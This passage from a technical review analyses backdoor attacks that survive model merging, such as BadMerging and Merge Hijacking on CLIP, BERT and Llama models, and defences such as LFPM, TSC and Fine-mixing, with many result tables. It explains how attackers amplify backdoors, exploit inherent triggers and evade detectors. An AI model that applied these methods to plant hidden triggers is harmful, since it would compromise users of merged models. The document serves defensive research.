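The threat model in *Backdoor Vectors* allows the attacker to upload only one model, but one of its attacks combines up to five backdoor vectors in that model. The attacker adds the vectors together and keeps only the weights on which they all have the same sign. When the uploaded model was averaged with nine clean models on CIFAR-100, BadMerging's ASR rose from 27% with one vector to 55%, 80%, 92% and 97% with two, three, four and five. Averaging the five vectors instead of adding them gave an ASR of only 28%, so much of the gain probably comes from the larger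 change to the weights. Limiting each account to one model would not stop this attack.

### Weaknesses that come with the base

BadMerging survives merging so well partly because its trigger exploits a weakness that every partner already shares with the base model. The attacker needs access to the base model's weights, which are public in most merging projects, and optimises the trigger patch until the base model itself tends to misclassify images containing it. Pawlak and colleagues call this an inherent trigger, as opposed to an injected trigger, such as a fixed patch that a model responds to only after training.

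The table gives the ASR after merging one backdoored model with clean ones. In the six-task merge, each of the five clean models was trained on a different task, such as recognising cars or traffic signs.

| Merge | BadNets, CIFAR-100 | BadNets, ImageNet100 | BadMerging, CIFAR-100 | BadMerging, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 models, one task | 0.2% | 0.3% | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| 6 models, one task | 0.3% | 0.4% | 34.9% | 97.0% |
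| 6 models, six tasks | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

BadNets almost disappears, as expected if averaging dilutes the backdoor. BadMerging still works on 84% of ImageNet100 images, although the backdoored model makes up only a tenth of the average. Pawlak and colleagues then merged only clean models. Injected triggers had no effect, but inherent ones still worked, so an attacker may not need to contribute a model.

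The film-review example needs one more term to cover this. Suppose the base's own weakness gives the attacker's label $s$ points and his upload adds another $b$. After averaging, the total is

$$s + \frac{b}{n}$$

With $s=3$ and $b=7$, the uploaded model alone adds 10 points, combining ten models leaves 3.7, and combining a thousand leaves about 3. More partners can never bring the total below 3, so the trigger will always flip a review with a smaller lead. This remainder isn't strictly a backdoor, since nobody planted it, but that doesn't help a user whose model obeys the trigger.

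Fine-tuning can also change the base's weakness. When Pawlak and colleagues merged more clean models trained on the same task, inherent triggers lost some strength, presumably because those models had all moved in a similar direction. The triggers did not weaken when the models were trained on different tasks, where the fine-tuning changes had almost nothing in common.

Averaging can't remove a shared part, so Pawlak and colleagues try subtraction. The defender plants a white-square backdoor in a spare model, computes its vector, and subtracts a fraction of it from the merged model. The defender doesn't need to know the real trigger or its target. The method relies on backdoors being similar enough that removing one weakens another. At a fraction of 0.3, BadMerging's ASR fell from 84% to 67% on ImageNet100 and from 27% to 21% on CIFAR-100. At 0.5, it fell to 51% and 11%, and clean accuracy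 dropped by about 0.7 points. Against the attack that sums four vectors, ASR on ImageNet100 was still 99% at 0.5.

Pawlak and colleagues call the method a simple baseline. They tested only CLIP-style image models, so their results don't show how large the shared weakness is in a language model.

### Merging models for different tasks

The last row of the table above covers a common use of merging, which is to combine specialist models into one that does all their jobs. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, studied this kind of merging when some of the specialists are backdoored. They fine-tuned CLIP for six image tasks and planted backdoors in the models for two of them, RESISC45 (aerial images) and EuroSAT (satellite images). The table shows each specialist's results alone and after plain averaging of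 all six.

| Task | Specialist | ASR alone | ASR after averaging | Clean accuracy alone | Clean accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 | backdoored | 98% | 86% | 89% | 73% |
| EuroSAT | backdoored | 100% | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | clean | 36% | 73% | 96% | 66% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | clean | 21% | 36% | 100% | 90% |
| DTD (textures) | clean | 23% | 26% | 79% | 52% |
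| Cars | clean | 2% | 1% | 78% | 63% |

Diluting the two planted backdoors with the four clean specialists barely weakened them. The film-review example suggests why. When all the partners know the task, averaging keeps the correct label's lead at 4 and cuts the backdoor to $10/n$. Partners that never learned the task add little to the correct label, so its lead also falls, to roughly $4/n$, and the backdoor still wins for every $n$. The real lead shrinks somewhat less, because CLIP can recognise many things before any fine-tuning.

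Yang and colleagues call the survival of a planted backdoor "backdoor succession" and the rise in ASR on SVHN, whose own specialist was clean, "backdoor transfer". They attribute transfer to a backdoor in weights that all the tasks use. Their tables support succession better than transfer. When the RESISC45 specialist had its own backdoor, the ASR on RESISC45 was 86%. In another merge, where the backdoors were in the MNIST and Cars models instead, it was 16%. That gap is hard to explain without the RESISC45 backdoor.

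On SVHN, much of the rise seems to come from damage done by the merge. Plain averaging cut accuracy there from 96% to 66%, and a trigger can more easily change the prediction of a model that is unsure about clean images. Three more careful merging methods that kept SVHN accuracy at 92% to 93% had an ASR of 38% to 45%, not far above the clean specialist's 36%. The EuroSAT results also suggest merge damage, since ASR there after plain averaging was 86% even when the EuroSAT specialist was clean and the backdoors were in the MNIST and Cars models. Some of the backdoor's effect may still transfer between tasks, since SVHN's ASR was higher when the other digit model, MNIST, was backdoored (89%) than when the satellite models were (73%). A merge of six clean models would separate the two effects, but Yang and colleagues compare their merged models with unmerged ones instead.

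Before any merging, the clean specialists' attack success rate also averaged 25%, and 42% on RESISC45. Much of these triggers' effect therefore comes from weaknesses that clean models also have, as in *Backdoor Vectors*.

Their defence, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), searches for the weights that a backdoor depends on and resets them to the base model's values. It doesn't have the real trigger, so it computes an artificial image disturbance for each task and uses that instead. With two backdoored models, DAM reduced the ASR on the two affected tasks to 64%, compared with 71% for the merging method with the best accuracy, but the ASR on EuroSAT was still 86%. With four backdoored models, the ASR on the affected tasks was 34% with DAM and 45% with the other method. Yang and colleagues assume that the base model is "clean and protected", and resetting weights to the base can only work if it is.

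Adding a second, clean specialist for each backdoored task helped more, bringing the ASR over all six tasks to 25% with DAM and 30% with averaging, close to that of unmerged clean models. Accuracy with averaging also rose to 84%, from 71% in the plain six-model average, so the extra specialists may have helped mainly by restoring the lead of the correct labels.

### The poisoned BERT that averaging repaired

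One result appears to contradict the arithmetic. Arora and colleagues report that averaging neutralised RIPPLEs, an attack that edits a pretrained model so that its backdoor survives later fine-tuning on clean data. They poisoned BERT using Amazon, IMDb or Yelp reviews, fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 data, and merged it with their other backdoored classifiers.

The base was poisoned here, but apparently only for the RIPPLEs models. Arora and colleagues describe their other classifiers as fine-tuned from the standard public BERT on SST-2 data poisoned with other attacks. Their description of the merge implies, but does not state, that they reused these classifiers. If so, the partners never contained the planted change, and the RIPPLEs backdoor was an ordinary minority backdoor.

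The size of this minority is less clear. If each RIPPLEs model was merged separately with the five partners, its share was a sixth, and the film-review backdoor would add 1.7 points. If all three were merged with the five at once, their share was three eighths, and the backdoor would add about 3.8 points, just below the lead. One partner also carried the BadNet backdoor, whose trigger words come from the people who devised RIPPLEs. That partner may have strengthened the attack if its trigger and target label were the same.

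One could test a shared base by fine-tuning all the classifiers from the RIPPLEs-poisoned BERT and then averaging their weights. RIPPLEs was designed to make backdoors survive fine-tuning, and averaging should arithmetically preserve whatever part of the backdoor did survive.

### Mixing in the original weights

If the base model is clean, it can itself be a useful partner. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to repair a single backdoored BERT classifier, so the defender doesn't have to find other classifiers for the same task.

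1. Reset the embeddings of the 200 most suspicious words to BERT's original values. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word.) Common words normally change more than rare ones during fine-tuning, so a rare word that has changed a lot is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues divide the size of the change by the logarithm of the word's frequency. In their example, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word less than 0.1.
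2. Choose a random share of the remaining weights and reset those to BERT's original values too.
3. Fine-tune the mixture on a small set of clean examples.

Across seven attacks on each of three review datasets, the backdoored models had an ASR of 100%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the clean examples left it there in nearly every case. Fine-mixing reduced the average ASR to 17% on SST-2, 18% on IMDB and 12% on Amazon. ASR stayed above 23% in only one of the 21 cases, an IMDB model at 66%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. On SST-2 the repaired models scored 90%, while BERT fine-tuned on 64 clean examples alone reached only 76%, so the repair kept most of what was useful in the suspect model.

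Zhang and colleagues assume that the official BERT weights are clean. Their method resets some of the suspect model's weights to the base values. This removes part of the difference between the two models, which must contain the backdoor if the attacker only fine-tuned. If the base were poisoned, the reset would restore the poisoned values, even where fine-tuning had weakened them. The search for suspicious words would also fail, because it looks for embeddings that changed a lot, and the trigger's embedding would be nearly the same in both models.

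The defence by Chen and colleagues also depends on a trusted copy of the original model, because the defender trains the clean partner from it.

### What a defender can check

A defender can compare a downloaded file's cryptographic hash with the one its publisher gives. A match proves that nobody altered the file after publication. This guards against impostors, such as the tampered language model that the company Mithril Security hid on Hugging Face in a 2023 demonstration, which Arora and colleagues cite. But a matching hash can't show that the official model was clean to begin with.

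He can also check the base and training data listed on each model's page, and avoid taking two partners from the same account. But the page may be wrong, and one person can open several accounts. If a trusted base exists, he can test the stated ancestry by subtracting its weights from each partner's. If the partners came from the same poisoned intermediate model, each difference would contain the same change $p$, so the differences would point in similar directions.

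That test produces many false matches, though. In measurements by Pawlak and colleagues, honest models fine-tuned for the same task have differences from the base with a cosine similarity of about 0.55. Across unrelated tasks the figure is close to zero, so a shared change should be easier to notice there, provided it is large compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting a backdoored base reveals nothing about its backdoor, because the base cancels out.

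To avoid relying on one base, the defender would need a partner model with the same architecture that someone else pretrained separately. Such a model probably lies in a different loss basin, so the defender would have to align its neurons before averaging, or use clean data to train a path between the two models.

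## Backdoors trained to survive merging

A merge can be backdoored even if the defender starts from a clean base and traces every partner model to a separate, honest developer. One uploaded model is enough if its maker trained the backdoor to survive merging. Researchers have published such attacks since 2024, first on image classifiers and then on language models. Several keep an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% in merges where an ordinary backdoor almost disappears. This seems to contradict Arora and colleagues' success with averaging as a defence.

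### Why an ordinary backdoor fades

Most merging methods work with task vectors. A model's task vector $\Delta_i$ is its fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the base model, and the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \Delta_i$$

The attacker controls his task vector, but whoever does the merging chooses the mixing weights $\lambda_i$. A plain average of $n$ models sets each weight to $1/n$. Task Arithmetic, a common method for combining models trained for different tasks, typically uses 0.3 for every model, however many there are. Ordinary backdoor training only ensures that the backdoor works at $\lambda=1$, when the attacker's model runs alone.

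Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, studied why such a backdoor fails in merged image classifiers. Their models are all derived from CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features (a list of numbers describing the image) with the features of each class name. When the backdoored model has full weight, the features of triggered images cluster in the region for the attacker's class. As the model's weight shrinks, each image's features move back towards where its content alone would place them. At the small weights used in merging, the features of most triggered images have left the attacker's region.

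A backdoor can survive merging if the planted change is so large that a fraction of it is enough, or if the trigger works at every mixing weight, including zero. These two kinds behave differently in the film-review example, where the backdoor has to overcome a 4-point lead. The table gives the points each backdoor adds to the attacker's label.

| Attacker's share of the merge | Ordinary backdoor | Amplified backdoor | Backdoor that holds at every share |
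|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| One third | 3.3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| One sixth | 1.7 | 5 | 6.7 |
| One tenth | 1 | 3 | 6.4 |

Adding partners eventually defeats the amplified backdoor, in this example once the merge contains eight models. Amplification also increases any side effects of the planted change, and clean accuracy may fall. The backdoor in the last column never drops below 6 points because most of its effect comes from a weakness in the shared base, which extra partners can't dilute. The attacker's own model therefore doesn't need to contain an unusually large change.

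For a CLIP-style classifier, some geometry shows why a trigger that works at both extremes tends to work in between. Let $F$ be an image's features and $T_c$ the features of class $c$. The attacker's class $k$ wins when

$$F \cdot (T_k - T_c) > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } c$$

If the features $F_0$ at weight zero and $F_1$ at full weight both satisfy this, so does every mixture $(1-\lambda)F_0 + \lambda F_1$. The trigger would therefore work at every mixing weight if merged features moved in an exactly straight line. Zhang and colleagues found that some triggered images avoided the attacker's class at intermediate weights, and they attributed this to a non-linear boundary around that class. But flat planes bound the class's region in this kind of classifier, so it is more likely that the features stray from the line, or that the trigger doesn't work at both ends for every image.

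Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, derive a limit on how far the features can stray. If two models fine-tuned from one base differ by $\delta$ in their weights, and the second has a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, the features deviate from the straight line by at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\kappa\,\|\delta\|^2}{2}$$

where $\kappa$ limits how sharply the network's output curves between the two models. The limit is highest for an equal mixture and grows with the square of the distance between the models. An attacker therefore has most to gain from preparing for the middle of the range, which is where merges usually land.

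### BadMerging and image classifiers

In *BadMerging*, the attacker uploads one model. He knows the public base model's weights and has training data for his own task, but he doesn't know the other models, the merging method or the mixing weights. He can attack his own task or another contributor's. In one of the paper's scenarios, he uploads a classifier for everyday objects, and once someone merges it with a clean traffic-sign model, the trigger makes the merged model classify a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. To attack another contributor's task, he needs only the name of the target class and a few pictures of it.

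The table gives the ASR when the attacker's own task was CIFAR-100 and the other five models were clean specialists for cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. Dynamic Backdoor was the strongest existing attack that Zhang and colleagues tried. The last column is for an attack on the cars task.

| Merging method | BadNets | Dynamic Backdoor | BadMerging, own task | BadMerging, another's task |
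|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uploaded model alone) | 100% | 100% | 100% | not applicable |
| Task Arithmetic | 5.0% | 20.9% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| TIES | 2.0% | 12.9% | 99.3% | 90.3% |
| RegMean (fits weights to activations) | 1.2% | 5.4% | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| AdaMerging (learns weights per layer) | 3.8% | 28.3% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Surgery (AdaMerging plus a correction) | 1.3% | 16.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% |

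The backdoor barely changed clean accuracy, so an accuracy check would not have revealed it. With Task Arithmetic, the merged model averaged 76.4% over the six tasks when it included the backdoored upload and 76.5% when it included a clean one.

Some existing attacks were stronger than others. Dynamic Backdoor optimises its trigger, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may give it some effect even when the attacker's model contributes nothing to the merge. The backdoors that Yang and colleagues planted were not designed for merging, but they also survived averaging across six tasks. However, clean models were already partly vulnerable to their triggers.

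Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of merged models from two to eight. ASR fell only from 100% to 92.5% on the attacker's task, and from 97% to 94% on the cars task. But these results are weak evidence about dilution, because Task Arithmetic gave the attacker's model a weight of 0.3 every time. Plain averages of models trained for the same task are a better test, since the attacker's share shrinks as the number of models grows. In those averages, the ASR of existing attacks quickly fell to zero, while BadMerging's stayed above 90%.

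BadMerging did less well in the ten-model averages by Pawlak and colleagues, with an ASR of 84% on ImageNet100 but only 27% on CIFAR-100. The two groups may have made different assumptions about the partner models when preparing the attack. Either way, BadMerging's survival looks less certain when every partner model has been trained on the task.

When Zhang and colleagues merged the five clean specialists without any CIFAR-100 model, the trigger already caused 96% of CIFAR-100 images to be classified as the attacker's label. Adding a CIFAR-100 model without a planted backdoor cut this to 18%, while adding the backdoored one instead raised it to 98%. So training for the task repairs much of the base model's weakness to the trigger, and on his own task the attacker mainly has to prevent that repair. This suggests that a defender should include a trusted specialist for each task that matters,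 which also helped in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

Keeping the other models in the merge secret offers little protection. Full knowledge of them raised the attack success rate (ASR) only from 98.1% to 100% on the attacker's own task and from 96.3% to 97.9% on the cars task. The attacker can also plant many backdoors in one upload. With 15 backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class, the average ASR was 96.5%.

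None of the four defences that Zhang and colleagues tried worked well. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to each class, and flags a class whose pattern is unusually small. MM-BD looks for a class on which the model can become unusually confident. Both classified every backdoored model as clean, before and after merging. One possible reason is that CLIP has similar weaknesses for many classes, so the attacker's class doesn't stand out.

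Fine-pruning deletes neurons that matter little for clean images. Pruning the uploaded model until its clean accuracy fell below 50% lowered ASR by a point or less. Pruning the merged model to the same level lowered ASR by 11 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points on ImageNet100. Scale-Up tries to filter out triggered images while the model is in use. With a threshold that would also reject a tenth of clean images, it let through about 43% of triggered images on average.

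### Merge Hijacking and language models

Yuan and colleagues built Merge Hijacking, an attack on merged language models. The attacker again uploads one model and knows the base model's weights, but not the number of other models, their tasks or the merging method. Because a language model writes text, the attacker can choose a fixed output unrelated to any task, so the same trigger can work on both the attacker's own task and the other models' tasks.

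In the main experiment, the attacker's model detects paraphrases, and the user merges it with a clean question-answering model and a clean hate-speech model. On Llama-3 with 8 billion weights, ASR was 100% before merging. It stayed at 100% on all three tasks after Task Arithmetic and was between 92% and 97% after three other merging methods. On Qwen and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, ASR was between 89% and 100%. ASR stayed at 100% as the number of merged tasks rose from two to six.

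The attack reduces accuracy only slightly, and a user would struggle to notice the loss. Before merging, the backdoored Llama model and a clean one both detected paraphrases with 80.8% accuracy. After Task Arithmetic, the merged model scored 74.4%, compared with 77.8% for an all-clean merge, and accuracy on the other two tasks fell by a point or less. Merging clean models had already lowered paraphrase accuracy by 3 points, so a user without an all-clean merge for comparison might attribute the whole drop to merging.

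Merge Hijacking behaves mostly like the amplified backdoor in the film-review example. A weaker planted change failed on the attacker's own task but, oddly, worked every time on the other two. A much stronger one cut accuracy on question answering from about 85% to 70%. The attack success rate was still high when the attacker's model made up a fifth of the merge, but low when its share was very small. Limiting the weight of any single upload therefore gives a defender some protection, though Yuan and colleagues' results with six tasks suggest that a sixth is still too much.

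The attack was less reliable when Yuan and colleagues merged their model with two publicly available maths models, one of them from NVIDIA. The attack success rate was 81% on paraphrases and 77% on maths problems.

They also tried three defences:

- A second language model rewrote every input before the merged model saw it. This lowered ASR from 100% to between 38% and 45%, because the rewriting often removed the trigger, but it also took almost five hours for 3,000 inputs.
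- CleanGen compares the words the model is about to write with those of a reference model and replaces suspicious ones. It cut ASR to 0% for the fixed output, but accuracy on clean inputs fell to between 57% and 65%. When the attacker's goal was a wrong answer to the task instead, ASR was still between 70% and 72%.
- Fine-tuning the merged model on 300 clean examples left ASR at 100%, and so did pruning it afterwards.

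Yuan and colleagues report an ASR of 0% for BadMerging on all three language models, but the test was unfair because they left out the method's trigger optimisation. Zhang and colleagues had already found that BadMerging without this step achieved an ASR of only 2% to 22% on merged CIFAR-100 models. They expected the full method to work on text too, but left testing it to future work.

LoBAM, an attack for models fine-tuned with LoRA, shows more clearly how amplifying a backdoor can damage the uploaded model. It enlarges the backdoor's part of the small add-on that LoRA trains. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a moderate version had an ASR of 0.4% on Llama, 76% on Qwen and 88% on Mistral after Task Arithmetic. A stronger version reached 100% on all three, but the uploaded model's accuracy on its own task was then between 0% and 18%, so anyone who tested it before merging would have rejected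 it. However, these figures come from a competing attack's paper, and LoBAM was designed for image models.

A defender who has the base model's weights could also measure how far each uploaded model's weights are from them and be suspicious of any that are unusually far. Yuan and colleagues did not try this check. It might catch a heavily amplified backdoor, but there is less reason to expect it to catch BadMerging.

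Testing uploads one at a time can also miss a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* describes MergeBackdoor, a 2025 attack in which several models each look benign but form a backdoored model when someone merges them. The attacker has to control all of these models, which is often unrealistic, but the 2026 paper finds that controlling one can be enough. A model can therefore pass a backdoor check and misbehave only after it is merged, so a defender has to test the merged model as well as its parts.

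### Why averaging worked for Arora and colleagues

The table sets the two attacks beside the six-model merge of film-review classifiers, in which averaging removed most of five ordinary backdoors.

| | Averaging as a defence | BadMerging | Merge Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | did not plan for a merge | planned for an unknown merge | planned for an unknown merge |
| Models | BERT text classifiers | CLIP image classifiers | Llama-3, 8 billion weights |
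| Attacker's mixing weight | one sixth | 0.3 with Task Arithmetic | one third |
| Partners | five, for the same task | five clean, for other tasks | two clean, for other tasks |
| ASR alone | 82–100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR after merging | 4–48% (clean model: 4–41%) | 97–99% | 92–100% |

The results conflict because the attackers differed. Both attack papers also tested an ordinary backdoor, BadNets, in the same merges as their own, with the same partners and mixing weights. Its success rate fell from 100% to 5% or less in the CLIP merges, and to 0% on all three language models. Ordinary backdoors therefore faded under both Arora and colleagues' conditions and the attackers' own, and the backdoors that survived were made by attackers who expected a merge.

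Mixing weights alone can't account for the gap, since Merge Hijacking still worked in merges of six tasks. The partners' tasks probably matter more. In the film-review example with six models, the attacker needs more than 24 points in his own model if every partner can do the task, but just over 4 if none can. This arithmetic is rough, because it also predicts that an ordinary 10-point backdoor would survive a merge of specialists, and BadNets did not. But it suggests that both attacks' main experiments were easier tests than Arora and colleagues' defence would have been.

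No published study seems to have averaged a Merge Hijacking model with a growing number of clean models for the same task, all at equal weight. For images, the closest evidence comes from same-task averages of CLIP models, but Zhang and colleagues and Pawlak and colleagues disagree about how well BadMerging survives in them. For language models, the closest evidence is the 2026 merging-conditional attack, whose ASR fell from 92% with two models to 0% with six. That attack aims to produce harmful answers and uses a different mechanism, so the result may not carry over to Merge Hijacking. It does show that an attack designed for merging can still fail when more models are merged.

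### Defenders' replies

The first defenses against these backdoors were only partly effective. In 2024, Yang and colleagues reset suspicious weights, a method for defenders who have only the models. In 2025, Pawlak and colleagues subtracted a known backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 defence, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), needs more from the defender, who must have a set of labelled images. They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. LFPM has four steps:

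1. Split the merged model's features into a part that helps it classify the photographs and a part that doesn't.
2. Learn a disturbance that strongly changes the unhelpful part and leaves the helpful part alone. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
3. Fine-tune a new model from the base so that it classifies disturbed photographs correctly, including when its features are mixed with those of the backdoored merge in various proportions.
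4. Keep a weighted average of the two models, $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$.

The last step is ordinary weight averaging with one partner model. Unlike the partners in Arora and colleagues' experiments, which had never learned the trigger, this one has learned to resist something like it. The near-straight movement of features that helps BadMerging also helps the defender here, because resistance trained into mixed features should carry over to mixed weights.

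The table gives results for six CLIP specialists merged by Task Arithmetic, with the backdoor aimed at the cars task. IBVS is Pawlak and colleagues' subtraction method. SAM and PAM are training methods that steer the model toward flat regions of the loss. The last column is for an attacker who knows about LFPM.

| Defence | BadMerging: ASR | BadMerging: clean accuracy | LoBAM: ASR | Prepared BadMerging: ASR |
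|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 86.1% | 100.0% |
| IBVS | 64.2% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 80.1% |
| SAU | 63.0% | 47.0% | 7.3% | 99.2% |
| SAM | 10.0% | 40.6% | 3.2% | 32.3% |
| PAM | 4.4% | 46.7% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% | 3.8% | 2.4% |

LFPM seems to repair both the base's weakness and the planted backdoor. Before any merging, the clean cars specialist gave the attacker's label to 79% of triggered images, while the repaired merge did so for 0.5%. Subtracting a backdoor can't be expected to remove this weakness, which existed before the backdoor was planted. Against LoBAM, LFPM had no real advantage over SAM and PAM, which had slightly lower ASR and accuracy.

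Zhu and colleagues also measured ASR along the whole line between the backdoored merge and the new model, and LFPM had the lowest total ASR. A wider safe range on this line helps the defender, who has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing which values are safe.

Without any defence, Zhu and colleagues' merged model averaged 64% accuracy on clean images, while Zhang and colleagues' averaged 77% on the same six tasks with the same base and merging method. A less accurate model is easier to mislead, so the rankings might change on more accurate models. IBVS lowered accuracy by about 21 points in Zhu and colleagues' comparison but by less than one point in Pawlak and colleagues' own tests, perhaps because Zhu and colleagues subtracted more.

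The prepared attacker tried to make the network represent triggered images like clean images of his target class, and to keep the backdoor working when features are mixed. This targets the two ideas behind LFPM, but his training objective did not include running LFPM and adjusting the upload until the backdoor survived. Path repair and TSC have not been tested against an attacker who does that either.

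LFPM's main tests also cover only image classifiers. It separates useful features from suspicious ones using a fixed list of classes, which a model that writes free text doesn't have, so it isn't a ready-made defense against Merge Hijacking.

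## Accuracy lost at the repaired point

Every defence that Zhu and colleagues compared on merged CLIP models lowered clean accuracy, by amounts ranging from about 5 percentage points for LFPM to 23 for SAM. Removing a backdoor doesn't repair a model that can no longer do its task, and a low ASR doesn't show whether it can. For example, a network that guesses at random among ten classes gives the attacker's answer to about 10% of triggered images, which would count as a successful defence under the 15% cut-off that Peng and colleagues use.

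### When clean data is scarce

Zhao and colleagues' 2020 experiments show how much path repair depends on the defender's clean data, with repairs repeated using between 50 and 2,500 clean images. The table gives each network's clean accuracy and ASR at the reported point on its path.

| Dataset and network | Point | Clean accuracy, 2,500 images | 500 images | 50 images | ASR, 2,500 images | ASR, 50 images |
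|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | $t=0.1$ | 88% | 80% | 63% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | $t=0.2$ | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| SVHN, ResNet | $t=0.2$ | 96% | 93% | 82% | 2.5% | 16% |
| SVHN, VGG | $t=0.7$ | 95% | 91% | 75% | 2% | 22% |

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor stayed mostly inactive even with 50 images, but the VGG network then misclassified 37% of clean images instead of 12%. On SVHN, accuracy fell and the trigger also worked more often.

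Most of the lost accuracy is unrelated to the backdoor. When Zhao and colleagues joined two untampered VGG networks, accuracy along the path fell by up to 5 points with 2,500 images and up to 10 points with 1,000. Some of the loss may come from less training, because they used 100 passes regardless of the amount of data. That meant 5,000 image presentations for a path trained on 50 images and 250,000 for one trained on 2,500.

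Whether 63% is acceptable depends on the alternatives. With the same 50 images, fine-tuning the backdoored VGG gave 46% clean accuracy, and training a new network from scratch gave 20%. Pruning followed by retraining gave 81%, but the trigger still worked on 82% of images. A defender choosing among these four methods by accuracy alone would have picked the only one that left the backdoor in place.

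### Why the middle of the path loses most

Zhao and colleagues found that the least accurate network is usually near $t=0.5$, whatever the amount of data, and they attribute this to its distance from both endpoints. Training bends the path away from the straight line, and the curve's formula multiplies this bend by $2t(1-t)$, which is 0.18 at $t=0.1$, 0.32 at $t=0.2$ and 0.5 at the middle. Near an endpoint, the network is therefore mostly a model trained on the full dataset. In the middle, it is an even mixture of two such models. That mixture may perform very badly if the models come from different basins, and the bend has to correct for this. The defender learns the bend from the clean images alone. With 50 images, the bend can fit those images well and still be wrong for most others.

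For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, Zhao and colleagues trained ten paths with each amount of data and compared four points on them. Average clean accuracy ranged from 79% to 87% across the four points with 2,500 images, and from 37% to 69% with 50. ASR was close to 1% at all four points with 2,500 images and between 1.8% and 3.2% with 50. With 50 images, a poor choice of point could therefore lower accuracy by 32 percentage points without making the network any safer.

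### Averaging models that share a task

Text classifiers lost almost no accuracy when averaged. The table compares the accuracy of the six-model merge that Arora and colleagues used as a defence with the average accuracy of the five backdoored models before merging.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 83.5% | 84.5% |
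| AG News (news topics) | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 89.5% | 88.9% |

Accuracy fell only on QNLI, and by barely more than it varied between runs. Conditions were favourable because all six models had the same base and task. When Yang and colleagues merged CLIP specialists for six tasks, plain averaging cut accuracy on aerial images from 89% to 73%.

Accuracy on one task is also a narrow test for a model that writes text, because a merge can damage one of the model's uses and spare the others. When Yuan and colleagues merged three clean Llama models, accuracy at detecting paraphrases fell by 3 points, a drop that a defender who checked only other tasks would have missed.

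### What TSC costs

TSC, which joins a model to a scrambled copy of itself, removed backdoors that path repair left in place, but it often lowered accuracy more. Its largest accuracy loss on ImageNet100 was with the Blended trigger and 1% of the training images poisoned. The table compares TSC with other defences that Peng and colleagues ran on the same model. I-BAU, like SAU, trains the network against adversarial examples.

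| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 98.0% |
| Path repair | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| FT-SAM | 83.9% | 82.0% |
| Light pruning and fine-tuning | 83.4% | 69.2% |
| I-BAU | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| TSC | 75.9% | 6.4% |
| SAU | 69.2% | 0.5% |

Only TSC and SAU removed the backdoor, and they lowered accuracy by 9 and 16 points. I-BAU lowered accuracy by 12 points, but the trigger still worked on most images.

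After TSC, accuracy on ImageNet100 was between 76% and 81% for every attack. Models that started at 84% or 85% lost 4 to 9 points. The SBL attack had lowered its networks' accuracy to about 73%, and TSC raised it by 4 to 8 points. TSC seems to bring each model to roughly the accuracy that the method and the defender's clean data can support. Losses were smaller on easier tasks, at most 5 points on CIFAR-10 and under 2 on GTSRB traffic signs.

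The point $t$ at which the defender stops on each curve and the number of rounds control the trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy. When Peng and colleagues varied both on CIFAR-10, raising $t$ towards 0.5 removed more of the backdoor and reduced accuracy more. Beyond 0.5, accuracy recovered and the backdoor came back, because the far end of the first curve is a reordered copy that computes the same function as the backdoored model. More rounds made the repair more consistent across attacks but lowered accuracy.

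The two settings, $t$ and the number of rounds $k$, can partly replace each other, probably because the original model's direct share of the weights on the second curve is $(1-t)^k$. This share is 22% with the settings that Peng and colleagues recommend for ordinary classifiers, and 56% with those they recommend for encoders trained without labels ($t=0.25$ and two rounds). In their tests on one such encoder, a single round at $t=0.2$ removed the backdoor, and they chose stronger settings as a precaution.

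That precaution reduces accuracy. On the ImageNet encoder whose attacker had targeted the STL10 objects, TSC lowered accuracy from 95% to 87% and ASR to 3.1%. Path repair left accuracy at 90% and ASR at 2.1%, so the weaker method would have been the better choice for this encoder.

### Repairing a model that was clean

A defender usually doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, so he may lose accuracy by repairing a clean one. Peng and colleagues measured this loss by running the defences on clean models. TSC lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10, from 99.2% to 98.3% on GTSRB and from 84.3% to 81.4% on ImageNet100. On SimCLR encoders it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points, depending on the task.

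Neural Cleanse avoids this accuracy loss because it first checks whether the model looks backdoored. It left all three clean classifiers untouched. But it also left accuracy and ASR practically unchanged on the CIFAR-10 model with the Blended trigger and 5% poisoning, where the trigger still worked on 99.6% of images. It probably classified that model as clean too.

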